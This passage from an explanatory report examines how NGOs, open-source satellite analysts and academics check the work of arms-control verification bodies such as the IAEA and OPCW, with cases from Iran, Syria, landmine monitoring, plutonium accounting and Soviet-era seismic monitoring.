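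Governments then became less reliable funders too. In January 2025 President Trump froze almost all foreign aid from the State Department and the US Agency for International Development, according to GIJN's *A Smaller Budget Means You Have Less Time to Work* (2026). VERTIC's income had already fallen by a fifth in 2023–24, although from an unusually good year. Its income was about £1.35 million in both 2020 and 2021, according to Open Charities' *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (VERTIC)*. In 2023–24 VERTIC also more than doubled its funding applications but won only about as many as before.

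The freeze does not seem to have threatened VERTIC's survival, at least at first. When its trustees signed the accounts in July 2025, six months into the freeze, they still expected to have enough money to continue. American funding for this kind of work did not stop altogether. The US State Department's *CTR Non-Proliferation Programing* (2026) invited bids for non-proliferation grants until 6 March 2026.

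### Can an adviser also be a watchdog?

The main argument for staying close to governments and agencies is that it gives VERTIC knowledge it would otherwise lack. Outsiders can't learn how warhead dismantling works from published papers, and the British and Norwegian governments would hardly have let a hostile campaign group host their first workshop. A government that shows VERTIC its draft laws has to trust it not to publish their weaknesses. VERTIC also recruits people who know the agencies from the inside and can tell an unusual inspection report from a routine one. Two of its five trustees in 2024 were former agency lawyers, Laura Rockwood from the IAEA and Lisa Tabassi from the OPCW.

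The same people may hesitate to embarrass former colleagues or the next donor, which is the case for distance. VERTIC described the findings of its IAEA project as independently reached and free from policy bias, and nothing published contradicts this. But donors can choose which questions to fund, so they rarely need to change a finding. American and Canadian money has paid for a lot of work on biological weapons and North Korea. VERTIC would therefore be well placed to notice if an agency were too soft on North Korea, and its donors would probably welcome the criticism. It would be harder for VERTIC to report that an agency had let American intelligence use its inspections, as UNSCOM did, because that would mean accusing the United States, its most frequent funder.

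The lack of harsh criticism from VERTIC doesn't settle the matter, because it may have raised problems in private or found few. Private advice might fix more than public criticism does, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone gave it or whether the agency listened. VERTIC is probably best seen as a place where future watchdogs can learn how verification works. Someone with other sources of income would have to make any public accusations.

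### The Harvard Sussex Program's record

The Harvard Sussex Program instead recorded what the OPCW did, every quarter, for years. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and Julian Perry Robinson, a chemical weapons specialist at the University of Sussex, had worked together for two decades before they formally set up the program in 1990. According to the Meselson Archive's *Harvard-Sussex Program*, they had started its bulletin two years earlier, and it eventually ran to 87 issues of about 50 pages each.

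Each issue of the Harvard Sussex Program's *CBW Conventions Bulletin* included a chronology of the previous months' events and a detailed review of developments inside the OPCW (Meselson Archive, *CBW Bulletin*). The June 2000 issue contained the 30th quarterly review from The Hague, which was ten pages long (Harvard Sussex Program, 2000). The series must therefore have begun around the start of 1993, when states were signing the convention and the OPCW did not yet exist. Readers could compare what officials first promised with what they did later, even after the diplomats and inspectors had moved on. The record was sometimes slow to appear; the chronology in the June 2008 issue stopped at January (Harvard Sussex Program, 2008).

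The program also put its complaints to the agency directly. In May 1998 it and Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with weapons, held a workshop in the Netherlands on secrecy at the OPCW. Feakes (1998), in *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation*, reported that 45 people from 20 countries came, including several OPCW staff. Participants complained that outsiders had very little access to the Executive Council, and that the OPCW could not even name the states that had newly admitted to having chemical weapons. One view was that such restrictions were a mark of "primitiveness".

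Participants heard that the OPCW, then a year old, had been deliberately cautious because it had to convince governments and chemical companies that it could keep their secrets, and that it might relax once it had done so. This was plausible, because they also heard that secrecy had become less contentious at the IAEA as its members came to trust it. But the OPCW's council is still largely closed to outsiders, so the caution has lasted well beyond the first year.

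The program was not entirely separate from the agency either. Feakes, one of its researchers, spent 16 months working in the OPCW's External Relations Division in the organisation's early years. This probably made the program's reviews better informed. The link to the agency matters less for a chronology than for a verdict, because readers can check a dated list of events against other sources, and someone who was there is likely to object to an omission.

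### Landmine Monitor does the monitoring itself

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires each member state to report every year on its stockpiles, its minefields and its progress in clearing them, but no international inspectors check the reports. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, took on part of this checking by publishing an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*.

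The Monitor's researchers, many of whom live in the countries they cover, compare the official reports with news, interviews and records from hospitals and clearance teams. Specialist editors check and combine their drafts, and governments can send in corrections. International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the 27th edition, lists five NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, on the committee that oversees the research, alongside the team's leaders and the campaign's staff. The Monitor also publishes some figures before they are final. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) counted 1,602 people killed or injured in Syria in 2025, more than twice as many as in any other country listed, and noted that researchers were still collecting data.

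The Monitor is willing to tell governments that they are failing. Member states had set 2025 as the target for all of them to finish clearing their mines, but the Monitor's senior researcher, Katrin Atkins, remarked that "2030 seems to be the new 2025." UN News (2025) reported that Oman had finished in 2025, the first member state to do so since 2020.

This model suits mines better than most weapons. Mines leave victims and often hospital records, and people living nearby know where they can't walk. A hidden stockpile leaves no such evidence, so a researcher without a right of entry can do little more than ask about it. Nuclear material in a locked building would be at least as hard to check.

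The Monitor has its own problem with independence. Several governments whose conduct it reports on, including Norway and Switzerland, have helped to fund it. Two of the NGOs on its committee, DanChurchAid and Humanity & Inclusion, clear mines, so they stand to gain when the Monitor calls for more clearance funding. Still, there is good evidence that the shortage is real. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that international funding fell by 5% in 2024, with the American contribution down by more than a third. Ruth Bottomley, who leads the Monitor's research on funding, told UN News that the United States froze its funding across the whole sector in 2025.

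### Ordinary citizens as inspectors

The physicist Joseph Rotblat wanted verification to involve far more people than any NGO employs. He left the wartime atomic bomb project on grounds of conscience, helped to found Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In the early 1990s he argued that a world without nuclear weapons would need "societal verification" as well as inspectors. The treaty banning the weapons would require every state to pass a law giving its citizens the right, and the duty, to report suspected violations to an international authority. Scientists would have a particular role, because they might notice when colleagues in a sensitive field stopped publishing or moved to an unexplained job.

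The attraction is that secret weapons programmes need many people, any of whom could report them. If a programme employed 1,000 people and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. But their decisions aren't independent, because they all fear the same police force. Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s must have employed thousands, and the IAEA apparently heard from none of them in time.

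Fear is therefore a serious objection, and a law protecting informants is least useful in the countries that most need it. Even a state that is opening up may punish informants. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in 1992 that his country was still developing new nerve agents while it negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authorities jailed him and tried him in secret, although they dropped the case in 1994. Critics also point out that many people would regard reporting their own government to foreigners as treason, and that open societies would produce more reports than closed ones even if they cheated less. Rotblat hoped that education would gradually create a loyalty to humanity. This might happen, but a treaty could not rely on it from the start.

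False reports are another difficulty. An exile may invent a secret factory to bring down a government, or a rival state may fabricate an informant. Inspectors would have to check such tips against other evidence, and each false one would waste their time and weaken their credibility.

Rotblat's scheme is also mainly a check on states, because the reports go to the international authority. If the authority ignored a good tip for political reasons, perhaps only the informant would know. Citizens could also help check the agency by filing a dated copy of each report with an independent body, such as a university, which could later ask what the inspectors had done about it. That body would need to protect the copies at least as well as the agency does, because a leak could get the informant killed.

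## Can open-source analysts check an inspectorate's findings?

Open-source analysts investigate weapons programmes with evidence that anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images, videos, permits and trade records. Verification agencies now buy many of the same images, so outsiders can sometimes judge whether inspectors described a scene correctly.

### Reading a mountain

*A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) examines an underground facility that Iran is digging into a mountain in the centre of the country. Sam Lair is an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, and his short post goes through almost every step of the method.

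An analyst needs a question that can be answered from photographs. They may show whether a set of tunnels looks like a missile base, but they cannot show whether Iran wants a bomb. Lair's images came from Planet Labs, an American company that photographs the area daily at about three metres per pixel. Lair credited a Twitter user, @BenTzionMacales, with spotting the site first.

The analyst then works out the place and date. Lair published the coordinates and used the dated images to put the start of construction in January 2026. Videos are harder to place and date, because the person who uploads one may get these details wrong or lie about them. Analysts match buildings and hills in the video to a satellite image, and use the shadows to estimate the time of day.

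Analysts can learn little from a single picture without a baseline to compare it with. Lair looked at earlier pictures of the mountain and saw that Iran had started tunnelling on the western side and given up after a few months. The rubble there was red, while that from the newer tunnels was grey and gold, so the western rock may have been bad for digging. Lair also compared the site with known Iranian missile bases, which have similar entrances. Elevation data from Google Earth suggested that the tunnels could be 150 metres deep, or even 200 or more. Fordow, Iran's buried uranium plant, is thought to be 80 to 100 metres deep.

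A second source is often the hardest thing to find. About a week later the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, published its own analysis of what appears to be the same site. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Institute dated the first visible work to December 2025, a month earlier than Lair, and left the site's purpose open. The second analysis helps, but both relied on satellite images, so they aren't independent evidence of what the tunnels are for.

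Lair called the identification of the site as a missile base a guess and explained what evidence would strengthen it. Missile bases have garages and buildings for checking missiles, which Iran had not yet built there. If Iran finishes the site without them, Lair wrote, analysts will have to reconsider. The analyst also publishes the images and coordinates with the conclusion, so a reader who doubts it can buy an image of the site and check.

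To check the IAEA rather than Iran, an analyst also has to know what the inspectors knew.

### Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Institute used the group's information to find both sites and bought satellite images of them. It published its findings on 12 December in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2002).

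They wrote that Arak "appears to be" a plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a country produce plutonium. The exiles had described Natanz as a factory for reactor fuel, but the Institute thought this unlikely and judged from the buildings that it was possibly an enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use, and Natanz would most likely do this with spinning machines called gas centrifuges. By the following March, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) had dropped the "possibly" and cited the IAEA's own description of the centrifuges as sophisticated.

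The Institute had therefore corrected its own tip-off, which is a good sign in an analyst. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* pointed out that the conclusion about Natanz relied on "other sources" as well as pictures. The Institute did not name those sources, so readers could not check them.

The IAEA already knew a good deal. The United States had reportedly briefed the agency nearly three months before the exiles' press conference, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*. Several member states had been passing on suspicions about Iran since the early 1990s. In September 2002 Iran told the IAEA that it was building new facilities for its nuclear fuel programme. The agency's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had planned to visit both sites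 in December, but Iran asked for a delay to February.

The Natanz case in December 2002 showed that the IAEA had too little authority, not that its inspectors had overlooked the plant. Under its agreement with the agency at the time, Iran did not have to admit inspectors to a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. The Institute explained this rule in its report, and the explanation was probably more useful for scrutinising the agency than the photographs were.

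Publicity also made it harder for Iran to keep delaying. Gerami and Goldschmidt write that the 2002 revelations set off one of the most intensive inspections in the IAEA's history. Even so, the agency's Board of Governors took more than two years to find Iran in breach of its obligations.

### Iran after the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another new enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran later let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged sites at least once, but into none of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant.

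The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began, nearly all of which inspectors had verified. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten weapons, according to an IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency aims to check such material every month, but it now cannot say what the stockpile's size or composition is, or where it is.

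Without access, the inspectors have been working much as Lair does, from commercial satellite images. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that these images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. In March it used such images to identify damage at Natanz and at a heavy water plant. But the agency conceded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that images alone could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity it saw at bombed sites.

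Outside analysts have gone further than the IAEA. The Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, from November 2025, concluded that Iran had meant to put the new enrichment plant inside the Isfahan tunnels. The IAEA has consistently said that it doesn't know the plant's exact location. It repeated this in its latest confidential report, adding that it did not know whether the plant held nuclear material. Reuters described the report on 13 November in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that they too believed the plant was in the tunnels. The Institute may well be right, but the IAEA has not confirmed its conclusion because it has not verified the location.

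The two also differ on centrifuges. In September 2025 the Institute estimated that the June strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The IAEA said in June 2026 that it could give no information on Iran's current inventory. Both statements can be true because the Institute was counting only the machines at three bombed locations. The IAEA has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, and Iran could have stored new ones elsewhere.

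By June 2026 the Institute was criticising the agency directly, complaining in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) that the IAEA's reports to member states gave much less detail about the missing uranium than its director-general, Rafael Grossi, had given in interviews. Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium likely stored in Isfahan* summarises his comments in April, when he said he thought most of it was still at Isfahan. He cited a satellite image of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel there before the fighting. The governments that direct the agency could reasonably ask why the written report left this out.

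The Institute also wanted the IAEA to discuss other places where the uranium might be. One was Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez 2026) found more building work there in 2026 than at any earlier time. This request is harder to judge, because if the agency listed every tunnel that might hold uranium, some governments would treat the list as an accusation or a set of targets.

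The Institute overstated a third complaint when it wrote that the IAEA reported nothing about damage beyond a list of affected sites. This is largely fair for the 2025 strikes, but the June 2026 report describes damage from that spring, including a wrecked structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

The Institute dated its criticism 9 June, the day before the governing council released the IAEA's report to the public, so it must have had an early copy, presumably from someone in a government or the agency. Much outside scrutiny of the IAEA depends on such leaks, and whoever leaks a document chooses who gets it.

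The Institute isn't neutral either. Its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* combined satellite images with information from the IAEA and from the Israeli military, which had carried out the strikes. The June criticism has a co-author at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that has long argued for a hard line on Iran. This doesn't make the points about the IAEA's reports wrong, and readers can check them by comparing the documents. It matters more for claims about what is inside a tunnel, which readers can't check.

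### Counting chemical attacks in Syria

Satellites are less useful for investigating chemical attacks, which may leave little to see from above. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98% to Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group.

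Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) reviewed reports of chemical attacks in Syria dating back to 2012. According to WHYY's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian Civil War, study says*, their evidence came from NGOs, monitoring groups, private firms, local administrations, international bodies, the media and open sources. They sorted the attacks into three grades of confidence, the lowest being "credibly substantiated". Gizmodo's *More Than 300 Chemical Weapons Attacks in Syria* puts the number of reports they dismissed at 162, about a third of the total. By May 2020, GPPi had collected 519 reports and accepted 349.

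The OPCW examined far fewer attacks. By the end of 2024, its Fact-Finding Mission for Syria, set up in 2014, had reported on 74 alleged incidents and concluded that chemical weapons had been used, or probably used, in 20 of them. It had therefore not reported on at least 262 of GPPi's 336 attacks.

Part of the gap comes from the two bodies' different aims. GPPi wanted to describe the whole campaign, including the two years before the mission existed. The mission examined selected allegations and had to establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. The OPCW's staff could not have produced a figure like GPPi's 98% until 2018, when member states gave the organisation the power to identify those responsible in Syria.

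GPPi and the OPCW mission also required different evidence. The mission looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that an attack took place, and prefers to interview witnesses itself and test samples whose handling it can document. During the war, its inspectors often could not reach the site. Most of the attacks GPPi counted involved chlorine, which disperses quickly and can be hard to prove afterwards. GPPi could count an attack without meeting the mission's requirements. An OPCW finding can also have legal and political consequences, so it has to withstand challenges from a hostile government, as the dispute over the 2018 attack on Douma showed.

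The gap between 336 and 20 doesn't measure the OPCW's mistakes, since the mission can fail to confirm a case without disproving it. The two counts also aren't fully independent, because GPPi and the inspectors probably relied on some of the same witnesses and rescue workers.

GPPi's count is more useful for showing a pattern that separate investigations can miss. *Nowhere to Hide* (GPPi, 2019) found that about 90% of the attacks came after August 2013, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. Most of the attacks therefore happened while Syria was a member and subject to OPCW inspection. Anyone who judged the OPCW's work in Syria only by how much of the declared stockpile it destroyed would miss this.

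### Lavizan-3 and Parchin

On 24 February 2015, the exiles who had been broadly right about Natanz claimed that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at "Lavizan-3", deep under the suburbs of Tehran (The Washington Times, 2015). They presented satellite images and a photograph of a vault door, supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation leaking.

In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, Baxter (2015) checked the claim that the site hid an underground enrichment plant against what such a plant needs. Enrichment uses a lot of electricity, but the site had no substation or high-voltage lines. Warm air vented from underground halls should have melted patches of snow, but winter images showed no melted patches. There was no tunnel for trucks, and more than a dozen images taken over ten years showed no motor vehicles on the grounds. The soil above the supposed halls had not been disturbed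 since 2004. Lead shielding also made little sense, because a few sheets of paper can stop the main radiation from uranium.

Most of these arguments are stronger evidence against a large plant than against a small laboratory, as Baxter partly acknowledged. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog where Baxter's analysis appeared, and a colleague got the strongest evidence by finding someone who had recently visited the site. The site made identity documents, as Iran said.

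Baxter also noticed that Wikimapia, a map that anyone can edit, had already labelled the site as the exiles had described it. An analyst who found the label a year later might have mistaken it for a second source. Governments can create the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) discussed an earlier allegation by the exiles' main organisation and suggested that its information might come from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies. If so, an intelligence service that "confirmed" the exiles' claim might only be repeating its own information.

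Analysts can also disagree about the same images. In the summer of 2015 the Institute suggested that vehicles at Parchin, a military site where some countries suspected past nuclear weapons work, might mean Iran was removing evidence. Iran said the vehicles were for road works near a dam. According to Ynet, the Institute then checked images from three dates in July and found no sign of road works. But *Vehicles at Parchin* (2016), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found nothing of "the slightest interest" in the activity and warned that misread images had influenced policy.

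The head of the IAEA then went inside the suspect building. He reported recent renovation and no equipment, which Kelley, in *Putting Parchin to Rest*, took as support for the sceptics. One would expect to find an empty, renovated building whether nothing had happened there or Iran had cleaned it up. The Institute later reported new information that Iran had carried out far more explosive tests at Parchin than outsiders had realised. This made the original suspicion about the site more plausible, but didn't settle what the vehicles were doing in July 2015.

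### Who controls the pictures

Open-source analysts also depend on companies that governments can influence. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it supplied through a service run by the American company Maxar. Access returned within days, after Ukraine agreed to ceasefire proposals. The suspension applied to Ukrainian users rather than the general public, but it showed how quickly the US government could cut off a customer.

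The restrictions of 2026 affected the public much more. During the war with Iran, Planet Labs held back images of the region. According to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), the company restored access in July to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. The images showed damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites. For almost four months, people who relied on Planet could not check either side's claims about the strikes.

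In the autumn, the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to a *New York Times* story summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that by the end of November companies were holding back images of the war at Washington's request. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), American officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using the images to target US bases. That fear is reasonable, but a government protecting its troops may also be glad to hide the effects of its strikes.

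The restrictions have not stopped all work. Lair published Planet's images of the Iranian tunnels on 19 November, and analysts can also turn to companies outside the United States, such as Europe's Airbus. But the IAEA now depends on commercial images for much of what it knows about the bombed sites. If the United States restricted the IAEA's access too, both the inspectors and the people checking them would lose sight of the same places. It would be making that decision while it was a party to the war and a member of the IAEA's governing council. Similar restrictions could also hinder attempts to study AI data centres from space.

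### The Berkeley Protocol

The best-known standard for this kind of work is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office released in 2020. They wrote it mainly for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, whose evidence might end up in court, but much of it also applies to weapons investigations.

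The protocol asks investigators to plan their searches and record them so that others can repeat them. When they find a video or web page, they should save the file with its address, the time of capture and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. They should assess the source and the content separately, since a reliable person can pass on a false video. They should also look for evidence against their theory as well as for it, and be open about their methods and what remains uncertain.

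A dated record would have helped with Lavizan-3 by showing that the label on Wikimapia appeared only after the exiles' announcement. Naming the Institute's unnamed sources on Natanz would be more open, but under the protocol, investigators should also protect people who might suffer for helping. An analyst can at least separate what the pictures show from what a confidential source added, so that readers know which part they can check.

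The protocol is voluntary, and nobody punishes an analyst who ignores it. It also gives no simple answer about what to publish during a war. Lair's coordinates let anyone check the tunnels, and probably gave the American and Israeli air forces no new information. The label on the site could matter more than its location, because both governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iran. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) noted that the available images do not confirm any nuclear link. An analyst who called it a nuclear site anyway might give the two governments a reason to bomb it.

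## How have academics tested the agencies' methods and data?

Satellite images of a plutonium plant can't show whether any plutonium is missing. The IAEA checks for missing plutonium mainly by accounting, and academics have argued for decades that the accounts of the largest plants are too imprecise to reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Academics can check the agency's arithmetic but not its measurements, because the IAEA keeps its inspection results confidential. Seismologists have gone further in checking claims about nuclear tests because they have their own instruments.

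### Balancing the books on plutonium

Nuclear accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors draw a boundary around part of a plant and work out a material balance, which compares what should be inside with what they find there:

*missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock*

The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost. But plutonium moves through a plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the equipment, and every scale and chemical test is slightly off. Inspectors therefore almost always find a gap, and have to decide whether it is too big to be measurement error.

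In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined how large a loss of nuclear material would have to be for measurements to detect it. Years later, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, another Washington group, still treated the paper as the seminal work in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Miller's example was a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium and might handle 7,200 kg of it a year. If the measurements have an error of 1%, the standard deviation of the yearly balance is 72 kg.

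If the IAEA accepts a false alarm in 5% of years, it has to ignore any gap smaller than 1.65 standard deviations, or about 119 kg. A real loss of 119 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be detected 95% of the time, a loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.3 standard deviations, or about 238 kg.

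The IAEA's significant quantity, its planning figure for one nuclear weapon, is 8 kg of plutonium. A state could take about 30 times that amount in a year before inspectors could reliably detect the loss with this calculation. If it took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing.

Large gaps in plutonium accounts occur even when nobody has stolen anything. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed room for months before staff found the leak in April 2005. The plutonium never left either building, but for a time nobody could have confirmed that from the accounts.

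### The IAEA's answer

The IAEA's first reply to this criticism is that a plant can calculate its material balance far more often than once a year. The table shows the effect of monthly balances at Miller's plant, which would handle 600 kg a month. It assumes the same 1% error and leaves out the extra difficulty of measuring plutonium in pipes and tanks while the plant is running.

| Balance and type of loss | Standard deviation | Loss detected 95% of the time | Significant quantities |
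|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly balance | 72 kg | 238 kg | 30 |
| Monthly balance, all taken in one month | 6 kg | 20 kg | 2.5 |
| Monthly balances, taken over a year, errors unrelated | 21 kg | 69 kg | 9 |
| Monthly balances, taken over a year, same error every month | 72 kg | 238 kg | 30 |

Frequent material balances make it easier to detect a state that diverts material quickly. They help less if the state diverts it slowly, and how much less depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel out over twelve months. But a scale that always reads 1% high produces the same error every month, so more frequent balances don't help inspectors detect slow diversion over the year.

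The agency also relies on seals, cameras and design checks. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, and a camera records people moving one. Inspectors compare a new plant with its drawings during construction, because an extra pipe is easier to find before concrete covers it. A state that wanted to remove plutonium would have to evade these measures as well as the accounts, and Miller's 238 kg figure applies only to the accounts.

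This is a fair reply, but it's hard to say how much protection the additional measures give. Statisticians can calculate the chance that a balance will reveal a loss of 8 kg, but nobody has an equally good way to calculate the chance that a camera is pointing at the right pipe. Cameras and seals also work better for fuel rods and sealed cans, which inspectors can count, than for liquid in a tank.

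In 2004 the IAEA reported that its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation had found the agency's inspection criteria "basically sound". The group advises the agency's director-general, so this was not an outside assessment. NPEC cited the finding but still thought the agency should put more effort into basic accounting at declared plants.

The University of Texas's Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project later documented accounting failures in Japan, France, Britain and Iran. Its summary, NPPP (2016), gives three reasons why technical improvements discussed for decades have not happened: the nuclear industry dislikes intrusive inspections, governments guard their sovereignty, and the improvements cost money. The IAEA controls none of these, so the project's coordinator, Alan Kuperman, instead urged governments to stop expanding the recycling of spent fuel.

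### How much is a significant quantity?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that also campaigned on nuclear weapons, challenged the 8 kg figure itself. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA's standard agreement with states defines the aim of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. If the figure is too high, inspectors can meet their target and still miss the diversion of enough material for a bomb. The NRDC argued that a competent state would need much less material to build a bomb than the IAEA assumed, and that the agency should cut the figure to about an eighth.

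The IAEA responds that it intended the significant quantity as a rough planning figure for a state making its first weapon, allowing for material lost in manufacturing, and never as the smallest amount that could explode. This answers the charge that the agency made a simple error in physics, but it doesn't really address the worry about a state that has practised in secret or had help.

The IAEA has not changed the figure for plutonium or the one for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Its recent statements about Iran still use the uranium figure. Iran's missing 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons at 25 kg each.

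A lower significant quantity would mean much more work for inspectors. In a store with 1,000 sealed cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, a state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight cans, and inspectors who opened 250 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the state would have to empty only one can, and inspectors would need to open 900 for the same chance. At Miller's reprocessing plant, the undetectable loss would rise from 30 significant quantities to about 240, although the amount of plutonium would be the same.

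So the agency has an incentive to keep the figure where it is, regardless of the physics. If it changed, the governments that set the agency's budget would have to pay for extra inspections or accept that the agency was missing its own targets by a wider margin.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Cochran had already had more success in a dispute over nuclear testing, by helping to collect new measurements. Seismometers can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away. In the mid-1980s no international agency monitored nuclear tests. American governments from Eisenhower's to Carter's had sought a complete test ban and seen verification as the main obstacle, but Reagan's opposed a ban altogether.

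*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes an effort by private scientists to monitor nuclear test sites. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, the NRDC proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run monitoring stations beside each country's main test site. The Soviet government approved the idea within six days. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and a Californian research institute lent most of the first instruments. The first station opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, all within about 200 km of the Semipalatinsk test site.

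The Los Angeles Times' *2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests* reported that one of the Californian seismologists strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but thought the experiments were worth doing anyway.

Both governments interfered with the monitoring. The Soviet Union had suspended its own tests in 1985, and when it resumed them in February 1987 it made the scientists switch off the stations before each one. A military official flew in a few days ahead and sealed the instruments. Restarting them took so long that the stations were down about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, since the aim was to show that seismometers could detect unannounced tests, and the shutdowns even gave the NRDC advance notice of Soviet ones. The shutdowns were still a serious weakness in a model for verification, because a state that can switch off the instruments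 can hide its tests from them.

The Reagan administration did not stop the Americans from going, but it restricted visas for their Soviet colleagues. The Soviet scientists could visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a rival measuring technique that the administration was promoting. The Soviet side refused, so its scientists could stay for only a week and had to choose the Nevada sites from California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

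The stations nevertheless produced useful data on Washington's claim that the Soviet Union was breaking a 1974 treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons. American officials estimated the size of a Soviet test from the strength of its compressional waves, the fastest seismic waves. But these waves fade less in the rock under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from far away than an American one of the same size. Without a large enough correction, a legal test could look like a violation.

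The stations in Kazakhstan recorded American tests of known size, which provided the first unclassified measurements of how seismic waves weakened between the American test site and Kazakhstan, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987). Cochran wrote that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. Other academics had already pointed to a bias in the US government's method in the 1970s, but the government took more than ten years to change it.

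The three chemical explosions of September 1987 tested whether the stations could detect a muffled nuclear test, which is a harder problem. A state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The scientists used charges of 10 and 20 tons, which they expected to shake the ground about as much as a muffled one-kiloton nuclear test. All three stations picked up strong signals. Waves from an earthquake near New Zealand reached the instruments just before one of the explosions, but the two were easy to tell apart.

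Charles Archambeau, who directed the project's seismic research, concluded that instruments could detect a muffled one-kiloton test near Semipalatinsk from well over 1,000 km away. He was judging his own experiment, and the result applied to one area where the rock carries seismic waves unusually well. But the Soviet Academy had by then agreed to go further and allow five stations more than 1,000 km from the test site. These could stay on during Soviet tests, and both sides would receive the recordings.

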